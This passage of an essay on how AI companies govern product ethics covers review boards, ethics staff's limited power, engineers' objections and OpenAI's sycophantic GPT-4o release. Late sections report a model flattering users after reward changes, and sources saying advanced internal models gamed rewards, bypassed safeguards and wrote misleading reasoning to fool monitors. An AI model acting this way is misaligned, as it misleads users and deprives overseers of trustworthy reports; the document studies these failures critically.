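Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Its other members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales, so people responsible for selling the products help supervise how those products are reviewed. The head of the Office of Responsible AI and her colleagues also report to a committee of the board. Microsoft's 2026 description of this structure does not mention Aether, though an undated ConductAtlas summary of Microsoft's website still lists the committee. Aether's current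 role is uncertain.

Microsoft's annual report explains what triggers a review and how many take place. It counts 450 sensitive-use cases, but readers cannot tell from that total how many products the reviewers changed or stopped.

### Whether principles can decide hard cases

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that broad statements of value cannot settle what a company should do. In his view, many organisations could agree on similar principles because they used words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which nearly everyone supports. But people who support fairness disagree about what it requires. Because their disagreement comes from different moral and political views, a better definition would not end it.

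The loan proposal at Google Cloud shows why a reviewer can't tell from a principle against "unfair bias" which system to build. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group would repay a loan but only 50 in the second. A perfectly accurate system would approve 80 from the first group and 50 from the second. That is fair if fairness means judging people by whether they would repay. It looks less fair to someone who thinks both groups should have equal access to credit, especially if the second group is poorer because of past discrimination. But to approve 65 people from each group, the bank would have to reject 15 in the first who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

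Reviewers therefore need something besides the principle. Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, where ethics also starts from a few broad principles, and found that AI development lacked four things medicine has. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Their profession has developed detailed norms over its long history. It also has established methods for turning principles into practice. Finally, courts and licensing bodies can punish a doctor who ignores the rules, whereas an AI builder has no licence to lose and works for a company whose interests may differ from the public's. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles may only hide deeper disagreements, and that principles alone can't make AI ethical.

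The usual reply is that precedents and specific rules can clarify vague principles. Judges regularly apply vague words such as "reasonable", because earlier judgments help show what such words mean. Google compares its use of past decisions to "a case law process".

For example, Google banned surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but the ban was of little use to a reviewer who didn't know what the norms were. In 2022, Google worked with outside human rights specialists and decided that any use of surveillance had to be, at minimum, legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. Under the framework it was testing that year, reviewers considered what the surveillance was for, who would use it and which safeguards would reduce the harm. They used the framework to assess Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land use from satellite images, and concluded that the social benefit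 outweighed the potential for harm.

Rules like these settle many cases. After Lemonaid ruled out credit deals, the next sales team with a similar proposal could get an answer without anyone defining fairness. But the comparison with courts is too generous, because judges usually publish their reasons, lawyers argue about which precedent applies, and the losing side can often appeal. Google's library of cases is internal, and the company can drop a precedent or a whole principle whenever it likes, as it did with the weapons pledge.

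The reply is therefore stronger against Mittelstadt's point about vague words than against his point about accountability, because a company's rules can be precise and still be bad.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set precise rules for what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. A chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and describe the child as attractive, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also produce false information about a real person if it added that the information was untrue. The document cautioned that acceptable responses were not necessarily ideal.

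According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were erroneous and conflicted with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not yet revised some other passages Reuters had questioned. Later that month, it said it was training its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers and to avoid discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with them. It also limited which chatbot characters teenagers could use.

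Meta's staff had specific rules, and those rules permitted its chatbots to flirt with children, so vague principles can't explain what happened. Hardly anyone who believes that a company should protect children thinks this is acceptable. Microsoft's reviewers now have a specific rule too, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires measures to stop chatbots from behaving like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for the young.

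Stone's explanation suggests a mistake in drafting. Mistakes can survive in a 200-page document, particularly if each department reads only the part that concerns it. But whoever wrote this passage specified an age and a limit, so they had thought about where to draw the line. Some of the people who approved it must have judged it acceptable or failed to read it properly, and both are failures by the people applying the principles.

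They may also have been under pressure to be permissive. Reuters reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had criticised product managers for introducing chatbot companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. An employee who objected to romantic chatbots would then have been opposing something he seemed to want. This could explain why several departments approved the passage, although the remarks do not show that Zuckerberg knew about it or that anyone approved it because of him.

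Meta's quick correction is further evidence that incentives mattered. It removed the passages once a journalist had seen them, and didn't need a new principle or any research to do so. Before that, the passages had probably done the company little harm, and removing them might have made the chatbots slightly less engaging.

### Advisers from outside

People outside the company are less likely to share its interest in a product. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters in 2021 that company ethics committees could be the best solution if they became truly transparent and independent, but that this was not realistic. Google and Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, both tried appointing outside advisers.

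Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to consider subjects such as military work and biased algorithms, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on immigrants and on gay and transgender people. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew, saying the council was not the right forum for this work, AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week. A spokesperson said it couldn't function as the company had wanted and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions, according to The Week's *Why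 Google has dropped its AI ethics board*.

The council failed over who should sit on it before it ever met, so nobody can know whether Google would have followed its advice. The petitioners thought James's views disqualified her from judging whether technology treated people fairly, but a council of only people they approved of might have had little credibility with conservatives. The disagreements that make "fairness" hard to apply also make it hard to choose who will apply it. Google also created and abolished the council on its own authority, so even a popular group of advisers would have lasted only as long as the company was willing to keep them.

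Axon set up its ethics board in 2018, and the following year it accepted the board's recommendation not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. In 2022, the board considered a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers and voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon then announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader use than the one the board had just rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project.

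The board had no power to stop the announcement. Even advisory boards inside an organisation often lack such power. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that three of the eight review boards their interviewees described had no decision power. Axon accepted its board's advice on facial recognition, which shows that a board without this power can still influence a company. The decision on drones was harder to influence because the chief executive, Rick Smith, was enthusiastic about them and wanted to respond quickly to a massacre.

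Resigning drew public attention to the members' objections and probably helped stop the project, but it also ended their access to Axon's plans. A company could give its advisers more influence, without giving them a veto, by agreeing to publish their advice and its reply before it announces a product they have reviewed. The company could still go ahead, but customers and employees would know what the advisers had recommended and why the company disagreed.

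## How much ethics staff can change

Axon's outside advisers could not stop the Taser drones, but they could resign in public. A company's own ethics staff see more of its products than outside advisers do, and they have more to lose by protesting. Their influence depends partly on what the company's rules require when staff object to a launch.

### Advising, being consulted and stopping a release

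Ethics staff *advise* when they give an opinion that the product team is free to ignore. They have a right to be *consulted* when the team must show them the product before launch but can still launch against their advice. They can *stop* a release when it cannot go out without their agreement, which gives them at least a share of the right to decide.

In the invented case of the children's medicine assistant, reviewers who could only advise might never have heard of the product. If the company had been required to consult them, they could have examined it and perhaps asked for conversations with weights in pounds, but the head of product could have read their objection and launched anyway. If they could have stopped the release, she would have had to fix the fault or find someone senior enough to overrule them.

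*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021), a guide from Northeastern University, treats who must consult a committee and what authority it has as separate questions. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, some product teams must consult the committee while others are only advised to, and the committee may or may not have a veto. Even a committee with a veto can be weak if consulting it is optional, because teams that expect a refusal have a reason to avoid it.

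Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives Meta's Oversight Board as an example of a body that makes binding decisions, though these are about content on Facebook and Instagram, not about which AI models Meta releases. A commentary in Fortune (2022) proposed a stronger committee, modelled on a commercial bank's chief risk officer. Its head would sign off on every AI project, and the committee could veto any of them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power, because the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

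### What ethics staff told interviewers

Four teams of researchers have interviewed people who do this work. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on the researchers' own fieldwork in the industry and on interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Most of the interviewees were team leaders with some formal responsibility for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them were volunteering time outside their official jobs.

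For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the full study behind the Stanford HAI brief, Ali and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, and most of the others were current or former ethics staff. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023.

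Most of these interviewees could give advice, but fewer had a right to be consulted. That right may have become more common over the period, though the samples are too different to measure a trend. In 2019, a research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that an ethics process had to add value for product teams, because otherwise "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped that companies would one day require a review before releasing new features. A small minority of those in the study by Ali and colleagues already had a similar requirement, with a compulsory assessment at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. By 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues were hearing about required reviews at several companies.

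Compulsory review did not always give ethics staff much power. One scientist in the 2023 interviews worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. When the ethics team joined a major product launch, it learned that it had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ali and colleagues explain such cases with *decoupling*, a term from sociology for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actual practices or results. Sometimes employees don't follow the policy. A director whom the researchers call Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team and saw no need to, since each product team had its own standards and launch metrics. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced at such a well-managed company, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted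 ten product managers they knew at big technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

In other cases, employees follow the policy and the product stays the same. Ahlawat and colleagues looked for such cases by asking what happened after ethics staff reported a problem. Their interviewees could describe in detail how they found and measured problems, but many knew little about what the product teams then decided. One ethics team had added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare versions of a product on real users. An employee there said getting people to act on the measure was a separate problem. Measuring unfairness takes a product team very little effort, but fixing it may require delaying the launch or removing a feature.

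Several interviewees thought product managers should have the final say. One was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful and affordable to run. This view has some merit, because a reviewer who is blamed for harmful launches but not for needless delays has an incentive to refuse too often, just as a product manager has an incentive to approve too often.

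At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held during a machine learning conference, several groups recommended giving individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so their views are weak evidence of what the wider industry thinks. Their proposal would also block many harmless projects. If ten people or committees held such a veto, and each independently blocked one harmless project in twenty by mistake, together they would block about 40% of harmless projects (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It would be safer to give one competent body the power to stop a release and give everyone else a reliable way to raise concerns with it.

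### Why advice goes unused

Reviewers often see a product when it is nearly finished. An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that teams resented major suggestions late in a project, and that most of the anger would disappear if the review came early. Suppose the loss from a needless delay is 1 unit during the design stage but 11 units in the week before launch, while the loss from a harmful release is 99 units at either time. Under the earlier formula for delaying a release, the probability of harm that justifies waiting rises from 1% to 10%, so a reviewer who raises the same problem later needs much stronger evidence.

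Some ethics staff adapt by asking for less. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams nearly always left ethics until the end, so this staff member concentrated on fixes that were still possible then, rather than more intensive ones such as collecting new data. Quick fixes can cause new problems. One company introduced a blocklist to filter out forbidden terms before public demonstrations of its main new products, and it broke some of the company's other systems. Interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before release about some of the faults that later dominated the news.

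Product teams have numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and their members' promotions can depend on meeting them. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about an internship at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unrestricted than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that was concrete enough, since finding it amounted to predicting the future. Without it, the company carried on as before, which left the burden of proof on the person raising the concern.

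Ethics staff learn to present their work as something the product team already wants. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the change would improve the product, as when a chatbot stops inventing facts, but fails when ethics and commercial results conflict. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a change would badly hurt the product's results and the company faced no legal risk soon, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release.

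Ethics staff can't compel anyone, so they depend on goodwill. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, used to find out who had the most influence on a product team so that he could get that person to attend when he presented his results. Others struggled to get access at all. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had to write a program to scrape a product's outputs to test it properly, because the product team had not provided a suitable connection. The teams that welcomed ethics staff often included people with a personal interest in fairness. Voluntary review is therefore likely to reach the most careful teams first and may never reach the careless ones.

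Ethics staff can also easily lose goodwill when a company reorganises. They may spend months winning over a product manager who then moves to another department. The student had three bosses during his three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Layoffs are worse. Several people in the 2023 study lost their jobs before or after speaking to the researchers, and after one company laid off a senior ethics employee, a volunteer there informally took on some of the work. Ethics teams usually have no product that brings in money, so they look optional when a company cuts costs.

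Someone who objects to a launch may also suffer personally for a delay that mainly benefits strangers. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought companies put unreasonable pressure on ethics staff who were too junior to tell a team to cancel its product. Many interviewees believed colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. A formal power to stop a release would have helped Dave in one respect, because using it would have been part of his job.

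### When review changed a product

Reviewers have sometimes stopped products, particularly when the reviewers included senior people. *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), Claims Journal's reprint of the Reuters story about Google's loan decision, draws on interviews with the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM. Panels of executives or other leaders had blocked or restricted projects at all three companies. IBM, for example, had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system.

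Claims Journal reported that Google Cloud's Lemonaid committee refused three other lending proposals in the year before it ruled out all such deals. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who worked on responsible AI there, and her counterpart in sales were both eager for a general ruling. A sales manager might well want one, because a clear refusal spares the sales team from pursuing deals that will fail. Fortune (2022) described another refusal, of a system that would judge how stressed support-centre callers were from their breathing and tone of voice. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud said the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

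The lending and call-centre projects were requests from individual customers, so Google could refuse before it had built much. It is harder to stop a product that hundreds of colleagues have nearly finished, but Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff at some companies had gained influence over such products too. At first, they had to go from team to team asking people to join a voluntary review. With support from the company's leaders, the review later became compulsory, like the checks for privacy and security. Particular people had to approve each stage, senior leaders questioned data that looked cherry-picked, and product teams had to make essential changes before release.

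The law gave ethics staff even more influence. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." During elections, public unrest or press scandals, companies also let ethics staff make changes that product teams would normally resist, and some of those changes stayed in place afterwards. Other disputes ended in compromise. In one case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the function because it was an exciting feature to sell, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system.

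Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch, so a successful objection may never become public. Most public accounts of such refusals come from ethics chiefs and executives, who have reason to mention them. Evidence of failure can also mislead. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, but an auditor could truthfully say this even if 49 of their 50 recommendations had been implemented.

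### Newer studies

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in the subject. According to the review, companies had made progress since about 2023, with more specialised jobs, more routine fairness testing and more oversight boards. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation of how a model behaves.

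In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers mentioned that companies often gave ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. That count includes studies from as early as 2019, so it can't show whether the problem has eased. In research from 2024 and 2025, practitioners still described deadlines that allowed only superficial checks for bias. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations. All four had clear commitments and ethics initiatives, but under competitive pressure their ethics functions had little authority to change strategic decisions. The paper attributes this to incentives and priorities, and suggests that it can happen even in well-governed organisations. Four cases are too few to establish how common it is.

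Most of these studies used the same method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies with interviews, which had 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Almost all the evidence is therefore what people say about decisions, and an ethics worker who loses an argument may not know that the product manager had a good reason, or quietly made the change months later.

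The interviewees were not a random sample either. Researchers in three of the four detailed studies found some participants through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar views. Many people Ali and colleagues approached declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who declined may have had worse experiences. The evidence also comes largely from the United States. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 21 of the 26 participants were based there, and only nine of the 161 studies in the later review included anyone from Asia.

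The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues are also old. They ended in July 2023, two months before a developer piloted the first safety framework. The interviewees worked for social media and business software companies, and their experience may not apply to safety evaluators at today's frontier developers, where test results can trigger written requirements for safeguards.

Ethics staff may also be wrong about who overrules them. Many believe that product managers make the decisions, and earlier researchers described these managers as gatekeepers who control most day-to-day product choices. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which examines how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI, instead presents them as upholding standards that senior leaders have set, with little independent authority over ethics. An ethics reviewer who has persuaded the product manager may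 therefore still need to persuade an executive.

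## What engineers know and what they feel able to do

Ethics staff who have to persuade an executive depend on what engineers tell them about the product. The engineers have seen it fail, and they know which tests they ran and which they skipped for lack of time. That is good reason to think they are the people best placed to notice danger. But they may have no power to deal with the dangers they notice, and some kinds of harm are hard for them to see.

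### What builders notice first

Engineers handle material that nobody else in the company looks at. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes an engineer whose team used computer vision to automate quality control. A potential client wanted help with "object tracking". When she inspected the client's videos, she saw garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the software would count a worker's rest as doing nothing. She may have been the only person who looked at the footage, and a manager who knew only the project's name would have had no reason to object.

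Engineers also know what a test did not cover. In the hypothetical case of the children's medicine assistant, the engineer could have told the reviewers that their sample contained no weights in pounds.

Some of what builders know is tacit knowledge, which they learned from experience and can't fully put into words. Someone who has used twenty versions of a model may sense that the twenty-first is different before they can say how. Companies rely more on this kind of knowledge as models become too capable for the available tests, as Anthropic did when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

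### What builders miss

Engineers divide large programs into modules, self-contained parts that one person can work on without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus found that this also divides responsibility. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects, across four continents. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but they tended to think dealing with it was a job for someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

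A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models saw no reason to worry about his method in particular, since people could abuse any machine learning. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not check them for bias. He expected the next engineer to know about the problem and thought the client who put the system into service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. Each had a plausible reason, but if everyone who works on a translation system reasons this way, nobody checks it for bias.

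*No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same problem within a single organisation, where several teams can share responsibility until nobody is answerable for the result. Widder and Nafus focused mostly on people outside the giant companies that build both the model and the product, but those companies also divide the work. Google, for example, reviews models and applications separately.

Sometimes the company is to blame for an engineer's narrow view. One participant had no time set aside for responsible AI, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

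In other cases the engineer lacks the knowledge. A student who was building software to detect cancer told Widder and Nafus that he didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how the amount of light affected his images. More documentation would not have helped him much, because he could not have interpreted it.

Social harm is even further from most engineers' training. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers thought of harm mainly as physical harm and ultimately left responsibility with the user. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. An engineer who decides that a loan model should treat a missed payment from ten years ago like one from last month, for example, may see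 this as tidying the data.

Talking to people from other fields would help, and engineers seem to agree. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and then checked their conclusions with four industry experts. Two-thirds of those surveyed rated collaboration between disciplines as important or extremely important for responsible AI, but about 30% never worked with non-technical experts such as lawyers or ethicists, and only about 4% always did. These figures are rough, because 30% of 51 is about 15 people and the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums. Rani and colleagues wanted engineers to become competent in both technology and ethics. The experts thought this desirable but too much to require of everyone, and one suggested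 what seems a more realistic aim, that engineers should at least understand the basic principles and know whom to consult.

Even a well-trained engineer may not weigh harms as other people would. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, report that AI developers' values differ significantly from the wider public's. In the earlier formula for delaying a release, an engineer's expertise helps to estimate *p*, the probability that the system is harmful, but gives her no special authority over *H*, how much the harm matters. A team's make-up may also affect which harms it notices. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, found that women, disabled people and people of colour reported ethical concerns more often than others. Only one of the 27 people whom Widder and Nafus interviewed was a woman.

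Self-interest also plays a part. Someone who has spent two years on a system wants it to work and be used, and may hear a warning about it as an insult. Pay matters too. Andrew Duca, founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew in *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that a developer can earn six figures straight out of college and eventually seven, and that at seven figures you will "turn your head to a lot of things".

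### What happens when an engineer objects

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers had a median of 15 years' experience. Seventeen worried about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Few of these worries were about AI as such. The researchers also sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business they called into question, and this scope had a large effect on what happened next.

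| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and traced it to a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that would deny some people insurance | The client dismissed the concern, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | A model to find people likely to take on debts they could not sustain | The engineer left and doubted that anyone would deploy it |
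| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The crane company was receptive partly because several high-profile accidents had made everyone nervous. Other engineers found that even a modest fix could be rejected because of the effort involved. One engineer's employer wanted an app to show where its workers were, and he proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but said the change was too much work.

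Engineers who expected to lose an ethical argument sometimes made a different one. A researcher who worried about surveillance wanted his team to stop building software that picks a person out of a crowd of faces. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for it and should build an easier system, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. They agreed. Others did the work badly on purpose, like the engineer who wrote a poor program for getting past spam filters. The team with the garment workers' videos kept putting the project off until the client went away.

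These tactics can work, but they hide the objection from the people in charge. The computer vision company never had to decide whether it would monitor workers in this way, so it may well agree when the next client asks.

Open refusal occasionally succeeded. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager that he would have to be written up or fired, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Most people in the study were less able to take such a risk. They mentioned children, debts and medical conditions, and one pointed out that an immigrant whose visa depends on a job may have to leave the country soon after losing it. People found it easier to object if they had savings or parents with a spare room. Some engineers found it harder to challenge a friendly boss than a distant one.

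Resigning let engineers avoid contributing to work they objected to, but it did not always stop the project. One person who turned down a contract found that the company hired someone else, and later wished they had taken the job and done it badly.

The study can't show how common any of this is, because Widder and colleagues sought out people with ethical concerns. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports on a larger group, using a 2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley and the surrounding Bay Area. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens, 74% said they would build it and 26% said they would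 refuse or escalate.

Miklian and Hoelscher conclude that developers rarely act on their ethics, but a hypothetical question is weak evidence for that. Many ordinary security features *could* help someone spy on citizens, and a developer might reasonably build one. The sample also wasn't representative. The reported figures combine refusing with escalating, even though an engineer who tells a senior manager about the problem and then builds the feature has acted quite differently from one who refuses to build it.

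In the same survey, 38% of developers at small start-ups thought their product was currently doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. Large firms may make less harmful products, or their staff may be more careful about what they admit.

### When testers felt that a model was off

The best-documented conflict between builders' judgement and a company's measurements took place at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI explained how the problem had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

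The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. People working on separate parts of a system can therefore miss a fault even when each has checked their own part.

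OpenAI then put the finished model through its usual checks. Automated evaluations measured its abilities and behaviour, and safety evaluations tested mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of users on the old one.

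OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the designers, however, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

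OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers despite the designers' unease. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call". Its account uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who made the decision or whether the uneasy designers had a say.

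The developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison (2025)). That is fair, particularly about the A/B test, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used signs of that approval to judge whether it was ready. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well, so the good result was very weak evidence about whether the model was flattering people.

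Even a vague warning, like the designers' unease, can justify a delay. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault in their behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has a 40/230, or about 17%, chance of being faulty, compared with 5% for updates overall.

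If releasing a faulty update is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. When the testers are uneasy, the chance of a fault is 17%, so the company should wait, even though the testers will be wrong more than four times out of five. When they are not uneasy, the chance is 10/770, or about 1.3%, and the company can go ahead. Good A/B results should reduce the 17% only if faulty updates usually do worse in A/B tests, but a sycophantic update might not.

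The conclusion depends on invented figures. If testers felt uneasy about half of all good updates, their unease would be much weaker evidence of a fault, and experienced testers might dislike a new version simply because it is new. A company could record its testers' doubts before each release and check later how many proved right. One failure also doesn't show that judgement generally beats measurement, since a decent test for sycophancy might have caught the fault before anyone had to rely on a feeling.

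People tend to side with the numbers in such arguments anyway. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) argues that AI ethics gives measurements more authority than people's experience, and recommends making the limits of technical work clear. OpenAI might have found the A/B results less reassuring if they had come with a note that the tests measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

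OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain models early. The first promise could make the most difference to builders, because testers would no longer need numbers to be taken seriously, though someone would still have to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

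The designers' feeling would hardly have counted as a safety concern in the sense used so far, because they did not yet believe the model could hurt anyone. If a company's reporting form requires a description of the harm, people with this kind of doubt will have nothing to write on it.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, by late 2026 many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future models only for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

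The sources told Mills that a model trained with rewards gets better at cheating as it becomes more capable, and may bypass safeguards if that raises its score. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. Staff also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

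An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurt its own interests. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither spokesperson disputes that staff have these doubts.

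Anthropic is right that an unreleased model can do damage. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reply also strengthens the staff's case in one respect, because it means the company still has to manage the risk from a model it decides not to release.

It is hard to know how widely the doubts are shared. The word "many" doesn't give a number, two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and the anonymous sources may be the people with the strongest views. Mills does not give their jobs, so readers can't tell how many had worked with the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues.

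Other evidence suggests that they are not a tiny minority. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that, partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models during cybersecurity tests. Both were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues had predicted that managers would listen if they might lose a large group of employees at once, and the letter may have worked for a similar reason.

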